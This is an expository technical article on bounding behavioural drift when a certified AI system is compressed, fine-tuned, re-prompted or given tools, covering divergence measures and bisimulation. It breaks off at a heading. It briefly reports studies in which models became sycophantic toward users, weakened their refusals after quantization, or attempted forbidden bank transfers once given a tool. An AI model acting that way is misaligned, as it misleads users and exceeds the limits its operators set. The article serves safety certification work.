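# Drift bounds for certifying a modified AI system: measuring, choosing and validating how far it may depart from the original

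## How a certificate for one system is carried over to a modified one

A drift bound is a claim that a modified AI system's behavior differs from its predecessor's by no more than a stated small amount. Such claims matter mainly in certification. *Certification*, an entry in the online lexicon of the US standards institute NIST, describes certification as a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets specific requirements. For an AI system, the requirement may be a maximum rate at which it produces a certain kind of harmful output on the inputs it will receive. The certifier runs the system on a large sample of inputs, judges the outputs, and approves the system if the count of harmful ones is low enough. When the developer later changes the system, the approval covers only the version that has been replaced.

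In an invented example, a certifier approved a medical triage assistant, a language model that talks with patients and tells them how urgently to seek care, on evidence that it misses an emergency in at most 1 of 10,000 conversations. The assistant writes about 500 tokens, or word fragments, per conversation. Even if it makes no mistake during the assessment, the certifier needs about 30,000 conversations to support the claim at 95% confidence, because a system that misses 1 in 10,000 would still get through 30,000 without a miss about 5% of the time. A single miss raises the number to about 47,000. Generating the text is cheap, but a clinician has to decide for every conversation whether there was an emergency and whether the assistant caught it. At three minutes each, 30,000 conversations take 1,500 hours. If the developer then compresses the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine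 its behaviour, from 16 bits each to 4 so that it runs on cheaper hardware, the clinicians would have to repeat the whole assessment.

Comparing the compressed version with the approved one seems to take much less work, because two answers can be seen to differ without knowing the right one. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, calculate that 451 unlabelled inputs can be enough to certify, at 95% confidence, that an update changed at most 2% of a model's decisions outside its declared purpose, provided that none of the 451 decisions changed. Whether such a result can replace 1,500 hours of clinicians' time depends on several premises and on how "the system" is defined.

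### The system as a rule from inputs to outputs

The original system is the version the certifier tested and approved, and the modified system is the changed version whose approval is in question. Each maps an input to a probability distribution over outputs, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software usually draws one at random. The same question can therefore get different answers. P(y | x) is the probability that the original system gives output y to input x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the modified system. For the triage assistant, x is everything the patient provides in the conversation and y is the 500 or so tokens the assistant writes.

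A harm rate follows from this definition. For each input, add up the probabilities of all the harmful outputs to get P(harm | x). Then average over the input distribution D, the relative frequency with which different inputs occur:

H(P) = Σₓ D(x) · P(harm | x)

With "harm" meaning a missed emergency, the triage certificate amounts to the claim that H(P) ≤ 0.0001.

The rule includes everything that stays fixed from one input to the next, not only the weights. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model, the external state that the operator supplies (persona, memory, standing rules) and an interaction protocol. When they swapped the model and kept the other two constant, the agent's compliance with its rules under pressure changed significantly for some pairs of models, although every model had reported full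 compliance when asked beforehand.

A certificate also depends on the settings the system runs with. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical answers, three quarters of them subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct answers. The questions tested whether the model would decline extra resources or power for itself. With step-by-step reasoning on, the two differed by about 1 percentage point, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the model trained on mostly harmful answers gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A certificate that omits the reasoning setting therefore doesn't specify which of two quite different systems it covers.

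### Kinds of modification

Compression is meant to leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Quantization, the method in the triage example, stores each weight with fewer bits (at 4 bits, as one of sixteen values), while pruning removes parts of the network. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes quantization error as noise that a network tolerates if the number of bits is well chosen. That may be true for accuracy, but refusals of harmful requests seem less dependable. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compares three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) before compression and 34.8% after. But in a different test, which supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful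 content more often than the original, by 6 points according to an automated judge and 19 according to human labels. The third model showed no significant shift.

A developer who checks only text quality can miss this. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 11 builds at 4 bits and found that 7 kept their text quality while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. At 3 bits, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found stereotyped answers on 6–21% of test items that had shown none at full precision, and the standard quality metrics did not detect this change either. Kaya's and Kadadekar's models have about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger systems.

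Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new and usually narrower set of examples. Usama and Qadir trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and found that the model changed 9.9% of its decisions on non-medical questions. Net accuracy on the non-medical questions rose by 1.1 points, although 7.7% of the decisions had switched between right and wrong. A limit on total change is no use for such an update, because the developer wants behaviour to change in one area and that change alone would breach any tight limit. Usama and Qadir propose that the developer declare, before training, the region of inputs where change is intended, and count only the changes outside it. Side effects can also go well beyond wrong answers. Kaplan cites findings by other groups that training on entirely benign data can erode a model's refusals, and that training on insecure computer code made a model malign on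 unrelated questions.

Further reinforcement learning trains the model towards outputs that score well on a reward signal, and a new signal can weaken an old one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o whose changes included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users had looked good, and that no deployment test tracked sycophancy. Reinforcement learning does not always have such wide effects. Usama and Qadir found one type of update that caused changes only near the noise level outside its declared area: training already strong models on mathematics problems with automatically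 checkable answers.

A new system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, changes the system without changing its weights. On 14 May 2025 someone altered the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok without authorisation, according to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced, and the bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the change bypassed the company's review process for prompts. In *CASPER* (2026), a well-meant rewording of the instructions for submitting finished work lowered a coding agent's success rate from 56.4% to 50.6%. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested a prompt that encourages tool use on six models. Five made safe tool calls less often, while DeepSeek V3.2 went from 21% safe to 50%, mostly because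 it stopped calling any tools in a third of the cases.

Adding a tool, such as access to a payment system, may change a system more than any other modification while taking the least work. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests with and without tools in view. Even when told to reply in ordinary conversation, all eight refused less often with tools in view, by 9 to 55 percentage points. An agent-style system prompt without tools had little consistent effect. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, set a limit of $1,000 per bank transfer. Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the limit in text, but with a transfer tool it made or attempted forbidden transfers in up to 85% of scenarios. Part of that rise comes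 from the experiment's design, since a model without a tool cannot transfer anything. A new tool adds outputs that the original system could not produce, so the tests used to certify the original contain no evidence about them.

Some changes are unannounced. Kaplan notes that providers update models without changing their names. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper tentatively attributes this to a silent change by the provider, but with only one function as evidence, ordinary randomness would explain it about as well.

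### Drift, drift bound and drift threshold

A common response to a modification is a partial retest. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, frozen set of high-value cases, to be rerun whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or main documents change. Such a set is good at catching failures that someone has seen before. It cannot confirm a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, because a few hundred cases would probably show no miss even if the true rate had risen tenfold. For this reason, there is interest in measuring the difference between the original and modified systems directly.

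Drift is the difference in behaviour between the original system and the modified one, expressed as a number by a stated rule called a divergence measure. A drift bound is a claim that the drift is no larger than some value. The drift threshold is the largest drift the certifier will accept without a new full assessment. Suppose a 16-bit triage assistant is compressed to 4 bits, and the two versions give different urgency advice in 30 of 10,000 test conversations. The measured drift is 0.30%. Allowing for sampling error, the tester can claim with 95% confidence a drift bound of about 0.41%. If the certifier had set a threshold of 0.35%, the compressed version would not pass on this evidence, because the bound is above the threshold even though the measured drift is below it.

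Bounds differ in how much of the input space they cover. For networks whose output is a number, Li and colleagues give a strict form that requires the two outputs to differ by at most ε on every input in a given domain. Their looser form requires this on at least a stated share of the domain, so that an otherwise faithful compression does not fail because of a few rare inputs. All such figures also need a baseline, the noise floor, which is the difference between a system and a second run of itself. When Usama and Qadir regrouped the inputs to an unchanged Qwen2.5-7B into different batches, 0.7% of its decisions changed through numerical error alone. In the triage example, that noise would exceed the threshold of 0.35%. Kang and colleagues therefore count a change as drift only if it exceeds the variation between reruns of the same model.

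Drift between versions is a change from P to Q, but engineers also use "drift" for two things that leave the system unmodified. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a flu epidemic sends the triage assistant many more feverish patients. In the notation above, D changes and P does not. Researchers on agents also use the word when a model departs from its goal or persona during a long conversation or task. The earlier turns are then part of the input, and the rule that maps inputs to outputs stays the same throughout the run.

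### The carry-over argument

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the name "assurance renewal" for the step of deciding whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim, and points out that a successful adaptation is no evidence that safety survived it. (The law has its own test, whether a change is a "substantial modification".) With a drift bound, the inheritance runs as follows:

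1. On the inputs that occur in use, the original system behaves harmfully at a rate of at most p.
2. The drift between the original and the modified system is at most d, under a stated divergence measure.
3. Closeness under that measure limits how far the rate of harm can rise.
4. The inputs on which the testers measured the drift represent the inputs that occur in use.

Therefore the modified system's rate of harm in use is at most some function of p and d.

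The simplest such function is the sum p + d. It applies when the measure is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, because "the assistant misses the emergency" is one such event. In the triage example, d must be very small for the bound to be useful. If p and d are both 1 in 10,000, the compressed assistant misses at most 2 in 10,000. If d is 1%, the bound rises to 101 in 10,000, which is too high for a hospital to accept. The certificate that needs only 451 inputs has a tolerance of 2%, so its guarantee would be even weaker.

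Premise 1 comes from the original assessment, and nothing done later can strengthen it. Its uncertainty carries over to the conclusion, so if the certifier has 95% confidence in p and 95% in d, confidence in both together should be only about 90%. Premise 2 requires choosing a divergence measure, which may compare whole outputs or follow the two systems state by state, and running a statistical test that supports the claimed value of d.

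Premise 3 is the easiest to assume without noticing. It fails in Kadadekar's case of a small Llama model. After compression, the model's text-similarity score had improved by 8 points, but its refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen by 68 points. Anyone using text quality as the measure would have been reassured by a figure that had no bearing on harm. When the premise does hold for a measure, the certifier can work backwards from the tolerable rate of harm to the largest admissible d, which becomes the drift threshold.

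Premise 4 concerns conditions outside the test, and the modification itself can make it false. A 4-bit triage assistant may fit on a phone, where people who have never used the hospital network will use it. Usama and Qadir give a partial solution. If no kind of input is more than w times as frequent in use as it was in the test, the share of inputs with a changed decision is at most w times the tested share. The same reasoning applies to p, so if chest pain is three times as common among the phone users and nothing else has risen by more, both p and the share of changed decisions at most triple. No such w exists if some phone users have a complaint that no test patient had.

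## Measuring the distance between two systems' outputs

The carry-over argument requires a number d that measures the difference between the original system P and the modified system Q, and a reason to think that a small d keeps the rate of harm low. Several divergence measures can be used for d, but they permit very different amounts of harm at the same value, so "a drift of at most 0.01" means little unless we know which measure it refers to.

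To see how they differ, suppose a patient describes chest pain to the triage assistant. The original system sends this patient to the emergency department with probability 0.97, to a GP with probability 0.02, and home to rest with probability 0.01. After compression, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03. For now, the output y is only this advice, not the words around it.

### Total variation distance

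Total variation distance, the measure for which the ceiling p + d holds, equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible outputs:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σᵧ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum is halved because it counts each shift in probability twice, once for the output that loses it and once for the output that gains it. For the chest-pain patient the distance is ½ · (0.02 + 0 + 0.02) = 0.02. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the distance as the fraction of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, 0.02 moves from the emergency department to resting at home.

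The ceiling follows from this formula almost at once. Let A be any set of outputs, such as all those that miss the emergency. The difference Q(A) − P(A) is largest when A contains exactly the outputs that became more likely, and their combined gain is the total variation distance. Therefore

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q)

The inequality still holds when averaged over the input distribution, which gives the earlier bound of 101 misses in 10,000 for an average distance of 0.01. A system can reach this bound by shifting 1% of its probability from correct advice to missed emergencies. Its distance is then 0.01 and its miss rate 0.0101, so the distance alone can't rule it out.

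The weakness is that the allowance stays the same whatever the starting rate. One extra percentage point matters little for a fault that already occurs in 30% of conversations, but it multiplies the rate of a fault that occurs in 0.01% of them by about a hundred.

### KL divergence

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities two distributions give to an outcome, averaged over the first distribution:

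KL(P‖Q) = Σᵧ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y))

A reader who sees a reply from P without knowing which system wrote it gets some evidence for P or for Q. KL(P‖Q) is the average weight of evidence for P per reply, measured in nats. The order matters because KL(Q‖P) is instead the average weight of evidence for Q over replies from Q. For the chest-pain patient, KL(P‖Q) is 0.0092 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.0132. They differ because the advice to rest at home has probability 0.01 under P and 0.03 under Q, so it counts three times as much in the average over Q's replies.

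To get from KL to a miss rate, sort all outputs into two groups, misses and everything else. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping outputs can never increase total variation, and a step in their appendix shows the same for KL. So if p and q are the miss rates of the original and the modified system,

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

If p = 0.0001 and KL(Q‖P) is limited to 0.01, q can be at most about 0.0038. (At q = 0.00376, the two terms are 0.01364 and −0.00365, which sum to 0.00999.) The compressed assistant could therefore miss up to 38 emergencies in 10,000 conversations, against 101 under total variation. Making a rare event 38 times as likely adds the event's new probability times ln 38, about 3.6, to the divergence, which therefore reaches the limit quickly.

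If the 0.01 refers to KL(P‖Q), p and q swap places in the formula and the ceiling is about 0.0105. The average then weights misses by their probability under the original system, 0.0001, so the extra misses barely affect it. Published figures often put the original first. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) defines KL this way, and a certifier who mistakes such a figure for KL(Q‖P) will set the ceiling at just over a third of the correct value.

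Pinsker's inequality, a textbook shortcut, bounds total variation by √(KL/2), with KL taken in either direction. A KL of 0.01 then gives a total variation of up to 0.071 and a miss rate of up to 708 in 10,000. The bound is correct, but for a rare harm it is much looser than the direct calculation.

KL also has no upper limit. KL(Q‖P) is infinite if Q can produce an output that P never produces, however rarely, and KL(P‖Q) is infinite if Q never produces an output that P can. Language models give every token some probability, so infinities are rare, but testers often keep only the most likely tokens to save storage. In one version of their measurements, Nikolić and colleagues stored the top 60 tokens at each position. To avoid an infinite result, they assigned a log-probability of −10 to any token that had fallen off the compressed model's list, so part of the resulting figure comes from that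 assigned value.

### Max-divergence

Max-divergence replaces the average log-ratio with the largest one:

D∞(Q‖P) = maxᵧ ln(Q(y) / P(y))

If no single output becomes more than eᵈ times as likely, no set A of outputs does either, so Q(A) ≤ eᵈ · P(A). With d = 0.01 the factor is 1.01005, so a miss rate of 0.0001 can rise to at most about 0.000101, or about one additional missed emergency in a million conversations. The allowed increase shrinks in proportion to the original rate, which makes the bound well suited to certifying rare harms.

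Almost no modified system satisfies a small bound on max-divergence. In the chest-pain example, only 2% of the probability moved, but the max-divergence is ln 3, or 1.10. Averaging over inputs doesn't help, because the bound on the ratio has to hold for every input. When the outputs are whole texts, a single 500-token reply that neither system will ever write can determine the max-divergence, and no feasible sample would include it. A max-divergence of at most 0.01 implies that total variation and KL(Q‖P) are also at most 0.01. That is a much stronger claim than a 0.01 bound on either of them, which is why it gives a better ceiling.

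### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of inputs, or of tokens, on which the two systems' top choices differ. It is easy to compute and explain. The chest-pain patient's case does not count as a flip, because the emergency department is still the most likely advice.

If each system always gives its top choice, the flip rate limits harm as total variation does. A new miss requires a changed decision, so the miss rate rises by at most the flip rate. With a flip rate of 0.01 on the advice, the miss rate can again be as high as 0.0101. If the systems draw their outputs at random, the flip rate gives no useful limit. Suppose the original advises the emergency department with probability 0.9999 and the modified system does so with probability 0.51. Both have the same top choice, so the flip rate is zero, but the chance of a miss has risen from 0.0001 to 0.49.

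The flip rate detects changes that an accuracy score misses. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually stayed within about a point of the 16-bit original, but in most schemes a substantial share of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For one 4-bit copy of Llama2-7b, accuracy on PIQA, which has questions about everyday physics, changed by 0.00 points while 6.09% of the answers flipped. Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the multiple-choice figures by 20–40%.

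According to Dutta and colleagues, the gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. The margin between a model's best and second-best options is smaller when the model is wrong, so a little noise is more likely to change its answer. On MMLU, an exam-style test, a 4-bit copy of Llama2-70b changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones, and some of those incorrect answers became correct.

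This cancellation can't be assumed for the triage assistant. It requires many wrong answers that noise can correct, and an assistant that misses 1 emergency in 10,000 conversations has almost none. Nearly every flip on a patient with an emergency is therefore a new miss, while a flip on a patient without one may only cause a needless trip to hospital.

The table lists the ceilings for a miss rate that starts at 0.0001. The amount of change that 0.01 represents varies between rows.

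| Measure, at 0.01 over the whole conversation | Highest possible miss rate | Misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0101 | 101 |
| KL(P‖Q), original first | 0.0105 | 105 |
| KL(Q‖P), modified first | 0.0038 | 38 |
| Max-divergence of Q from P | 0.000101 | 1.01 |
| Flip rate of the advice, top choice always given | 0.0101 | 101 |
| Flip rate of the advice, output drawn at random | no useful limit | – |

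### Rewording and reversed advice

Real outputs are texts, and the formulas above ignore how similar two different texts are. Suppose the original always writes "Please go to the emergency department now" and the modified system always writes "You should head to A&E straight away". No patient is worse off, but total variation is 1, its maximum, KL is infinite, and every reply is a flip.

Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B with their originals on tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction-following. Among the versions close to the original, KL rose with the number of answers that changed between right and wrong (rank correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral). It had no detectable relation to the overall score (0.00 and −0.24), though these groups had only 17 and 16 members, so a moderate relation could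 have gone unnoticed. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that a model's code can depart from the original's wording without breaking, because many differently worded programs meet the same specification. Among the badly damaged versions, higher KL went with lower scores (−0.80 and −0.94). KL therefore seems useful for detecting serious damage, but not much use for choosing between two good copies.

The opposite error, measuring little drift when the meaning has changed a lot, is more dangerous. If two 500-token replies are identical except that one has "not" in front of "need to go to hospital", they differ in 0.2% of their tokens, and any measure that averages over words will show a tiny drift even though the advice is reversed. In a real example from Dutta and colleagues, a 16-bit Llama2-70b was asked what happens to a satellite's orbit when its speed falls, and it answered that the radius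 will increase. The 8-bit copy began with nearly the same sentences but said "decrease" instead of "increase", then justified this with incorrect physics. The 8-bit copy's accuracy on MMLU was within 1 point of the original's.

Wasserstein distance takes account of how different the outputs are. Someone first has to choose a cost c(y, y′) for replacing output y with y′. The distance is then the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into the other:

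W(P, Q) = min E[c(y, y′)]

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing outputs of P with outputs of Q. Let the cost be the number of steps on the scale from emergency department to GP to home. For the chest-pain patient, 0.02 of the probability moves two steps, so W = 0.04. Had the same 0.02 moved only to the GP, W would be 0.02, while total variation is 0.02 either way. If every replacement costs 1, Wasserstein distance and total variation are the same thing.

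The limit that the Wasserstein distance W places on harm depends on the gap g, the smallest cost of replacing a harmless output with a harmful one. If P(A) and Q(A) are the probabilities of a harmful output from the original and modified systems, then Q(A) ≤ P(A) + W/g, because each unit of added harm probability contributes at least g to W. When the cost is the number of changed words, g is a single word. Harmlessly rewording five words in every tenth reply then gives W = 0.5, which permits a miss rate of over 50%. An automatic text-similarity score may be worse still, because sentences with and without a "not" can score as near-identical. The measure's usefulness therefore depends on the cost, and designing a cost that puts a large gap between safe and unsafe advice requires most of the clinical judgement that the certifier hoped to avoid.

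### From one token to a whole conversation

Compression studies mostly report distances per token, but a patient receives about 500 tokens. For KL the conversion is exact. By the chain rule, the KL of the whole text is the sum of the KLs of the individual tokens, each averaged over the beginnings that could precede it:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E[ KL( Q(next token | text so far) ‖ P(next token | text so far) ) ]

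To keep the KL of a 500-token conversation at or below 0.01, the average KL per token must not exceed 0.00002. The patient's messages add nothing to the sum, provided the patient would respond the same way to the same text, whichever system wrote it. Likewise, when an agent acts in steps, its tool calls add to the sum but the tools' responses do not, as long as the tools are unchanged.

Total variation distance has no such exact sum, but it does have an upper bound. The bound comes from running the two systems side by side, with their random draws arranged so that they choose the same token as often as their probabilities allow. The probability that they choose different tokens at a given step then equals the total variation distance at that step. If this distance is at most 0.001 at every token, the systems choose the same 500 tokens with a probability of at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, about 0.61, so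 the distance over the whole conversation is at most about 0.39. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point per token could therefore let the triage assistant miss an emergency in 39% of conversations. If 0.001 is only the average over tokens, the bound is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, because all of the drift may occur at the one word that decides the case.

Whether drift comes near this ceiling depends on where the probability moves. Suppose the original always writes the same text, and at each token the modified system has a 0.001 probability of starting on a wrong diagnosis. The distance then reaches 0.39. Now suppose each token is an even choice between two words, and compression changes the probability of one of them from 0.500 to 0.501. Total variation per token is again 0.001, but KL is only 0.000002 per token, or 0.001 in all, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation over the conversation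 is at most 0.022. A tester who has measured both total variation and KL can use whichever gives the lower ceiling.

The benchmark results show signs that differences accumulate over longer outputs. Dutta and colleagues found that 8-bit and 4-bit copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models flipped 12–19% of answers on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems. The same models flipped 2–5% of answers on TriviaQA, which asks for short facts. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because the mathematics problems were also harder for these models, and harder tasks showed more flips even when the answer was a single letter.

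### Whose text the testers compare the systems on

The chain rule averages over beginnings of the text, which the modified system must generate for KL(Q‖P) and the original for KL(P‖Q). The usual laboratory method, known as teacher forcing, suits KL(P‖Q). Testers take a text generated by the original and, at each position, record both systems' next-token probabilities given the original's text up to that point, regardless of which tokens the modified system would have chosen.

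Suppose the original's fortieth token begins the word "cardiac", and the compressed assistant would write "indigestion" there with probability 0.02. Teacher forcing records a difference of 0.02 at this position, then supplies "cardiac" and continues, and the two systems may agree perfectly on the remaining 460 tokens. In use, the compressed assistant continues from "indigestion" in 2% of such conversations, and the test does not measure what it says next.

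For total variation, this gap doesn't make the bound invalid. The sum of the per-token distances along the original's text already includes the 0.02, and the bound treats every conversation in which the systems have diverged as a possible miss. The bound does require testers to sample the texts using the original's own probabilities. Many testers instead use greedy decoding, in which the system always writes its most likely token. This produces only one text per prompt, and is appropriate only if the assistant also uses greedy decoding in the clinic. In that case, flips are the relevant measure, because the two texts diverge at the first flip. If 1% of tokens flip independently of one another, more than 99% of 500-token conversations will contain at least one flip.

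Measurements on text written by a third party don't support any bound on conversations. The main KL figures of Nikolić and colleagues come from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These figures are convenient for comparing compressed models, but neither system would write those articles in reply to a patient.

### How token distances convert into changed decisions

A developer who compresses a model can often find a published KL figure for the method, but also wants to know how many of the model's decisions will change. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied this using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations were of nine kinds, including rounding the weights, pruning, removing whole layers and adding random noise. For each model and each of five text collections, Felicio either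 had the original generate text greedily or used existing text, then compared the original and the copy on the same words by teacher forcing.

The share of tokens whose top choice changed was close to the average total variation distance, without any fitted constant. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The share also grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, but the constant of proportionality varied fourfold between models and texts.

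Most of that variation comes from averaging. If 100 tokens each have a KL of 0.01, the average of the square roots is 0.1. If one token has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have none, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average of the square roots falls to 0.01, so the expected number of flips is about ten times smaller. In mathematics solutions, where most tokens are nearly certain, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, while in ordinary prose it is spread more evenly.

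KL divergence can put compressed models in the wrong order. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the one with more flips had the larger divergence. KL was wrong in 0.2% of pairs for the same model on the same text, 8.1% for one model on different texts, and 10.8% across both models and texts. Total variation was wrong in 0.0%, 0.7% and 1.3%, respectively. So KL is fine for comparing methods within one test, but total variation is better for comparing figures from different reports.

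No theorem guarantees that the ratio will be near one. Felicio proves that a token can flip only if the total variation at that position is at least half the difference between the probabilities the original model gives its two most likely tokens. The resulting limit on flips is several times higher than what compression produces. The ratio seems to stay near one because compression disturbs a model's token scores much as random noise would. Fine-tuning may not, and Felicio warns that fine-tuned models "must be checked, not assumed".

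Two sets of preregistered predictions tested how far the pattern extends. The first set covered eight of the same models on a new kind of text, Python programs. The ratio of flips to total variation was 0.98–1.05 across all eight, within the registered range of 0.76–1.29, although that range was wide enough to make this fairly easy. None of the eight passed the test that all families of alteration follow one KL curve to within 5.5%, and the predicted KL conversion factor was off by more than 15% in five.

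The second set used three new models, this time including compressed versions that run on real low-precision software. Of the 38 compressed versions, 37 stayed within the expected band. On code, the typical ratio fell below its registered minimum of 0.99 for two models, Mistral-Nemo (0.91) and, marginally, Granite (0.987). When Felicio used one text collection to predict flips on another, the predictions were off by 9.5–15.6% with total variation, against a registered limit of 10%, and by 34–53% with KL. An 8-bit floating-point format remained untested because most of its runs produced invalid numbers.

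Flips per token and flips per answer are different quantities. For a 4-bit copy of the model Teuken-7B, Qamar and colleagues report a total variation of 0.56 on PIQA but only 4.84% of answers flipped. These figures don't contradict a ratio near one, because the total variation concerns the single token that follows the prompt, over the entire vocabulary, while the flips concern which of two complete answers the model prefers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flipped 4.08% of PIQA answers under the same 4-bit method, with total variation distances of 0.215 and 0.030 respectively. A certifier therefore can't infer changes in a system's advice from a token-level distance without measuring how the two are related for that system.

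The number of changed decisions also does not determine how they affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL on mathematics problems, 0.10 nats per token, and almost the same flip rate. One had lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8.

These measurements also indicate how much a whole conversation would drift. With plain rounding of the weights, the median KL(P‖Q) in Felicio's study was 0.0009 nats per token at 8 bits and 0.108 at 4 bits. If the triage assistant behaved similarly, the drift over 500 tokens would be 0.45 nats at 8 bits and 54 nats at 4 bits. By the formula for KL(P‖Q), 0.45 nats allow a miss rate of up to about 36%, and 54 nats allow practically any miss rate. The study used different models and texts, and better 4-bit methods do less damage than plain rounding, but these differences don't close a gap of several orders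 of magnitude. For the compression in the example, a bound on the full text of the conversation is therefore valid but useless.

Testers can avoid this problem by grouping the outputs before measuring. If they reduce each conversation to the urgency level it recommends, harmless rewording no longer counts, a "not" that reverses the recommendation counts in full, and by the grouping theorem the drift cannot increase. The earlier example, in which 30 of 10,000 conversations changed recommendation, measured drift this way, and nearly all 10,000 texts could still have been different. This method requires a person or program to extract the recommendation from each reply correctly. The bound also covers only the urgency level, so a reply that sends the patient to the right place but gives the wrong dose of aspirin counts as no drift.

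## Bisimulation: comparing two systems state by state

Total variation, KL divergence and flip rates compare the completed outputs of two systems. During a conversation or a longer task, however, the user keeps adding input, and what can happen next depends on the point the exchange has reached. Bisimulation compares two systems at every such point. Robin Milner and David Park developed it around 1980 as part of the theory of interacting programs, and its graded versions can serve as divergence measures.

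### Two vending machines

A textbook example has two vending machines that sell tea and coffee. On machine A, both drink buttons work after the customer inserts a coin. On machine B, inserting a coin randomly enables only one of the two buttons. Both machines allow the same sequences: a coin alone, a coin followed by tea, or a coin followed by coffee. Comparing these sequences therefore can't distinguish the machines, even though a customer who wants coffee can always get it from A but only sometimes from B.

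A bisimulation is a set of pairs of states, with one state from each system in every pair. For each pair (s, t) in the set, two conditions hold:

1. Whenever s can move to a state s′ under some label, t can move under the same label to a state t′ such that (s′, t′) is also in the set.
2. Whenever t can move, s can match the move in the same way.

A label is anything a user can do or observe, such as inserting the coin or pressing the tea button. Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains the pair of their starting states.

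The vending machines fail this test. Suppose the coin takes B to the state where only tea is available. A can match this only by moving to the state where both buttons work, so the set would have to contain that pair of states. It can't, because A could then serve coffee and B couldn't match it.

An AI system can resemble machine B if it has memory that the user doesn't see. Suppose the original triage assistant chooses an urgency level at the end of the conversation, while a modified version chooses one after the first message and stores it. Both versions might be able to produce the same transcripts. But if a patient doesn't mention chest pain until the third message, the urgency level stored by the modified version may already guarantee that the patient will be told to rest at home.

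### Matching probabilities exactly

The definition above concerns only which moves are possible. Around 1990, Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended it to systems that move at random. Their version groups states into classes, and two states may share a class only if, under every label, they have the same probability of moving into each class. Moving to one state in a class with probability 0.6 therefore matches moving to two states in that class with probability 0.3 each.

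Exact equality is too strict a test for learned systems. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) gives an example of two states that each lead to a rewarding state with some probability. The two states are bisimilar only if those probabilities are identical, however small the reward. Compressing the triage assistant changes almost every probability it assigns, even if only in the sixth decimal place. The exact test would therefore return "not bisimilar" for both a harmless compression and a disastrous one.

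Matching states can also be stricter than a certifier needs. Suppose two systems each show a red or green light after the user's second button press, with the color decided by a coin toss. One system tosses the coin at the first press and the other at the second. No user can tell the systems apart, but their states after the first press don't match, because in one of them the result is already settled. Deng, Du and Gebler (2018), in *Modal Characterisations of Behavioral Pseudometrics*, analyze an example with this structure and find a state-by-state distance of ½ on a scale from 0 to 1.

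*Distribution-based Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (Yang, Jansen and Zhang, 2017) defines a looser equivalence that matches whole probability distributions over states. This amounts to comparing the probabilities of sequences, so the two coin-tossing systems are equivalent. The vending machines remain different, because pressing the coffee button after a coin always works on A and only sometimes on B. If a certifier judges harm from the transcript alone, the looser equivalence is enough, and matching state by state is stricter than necessary.

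### A graded distance

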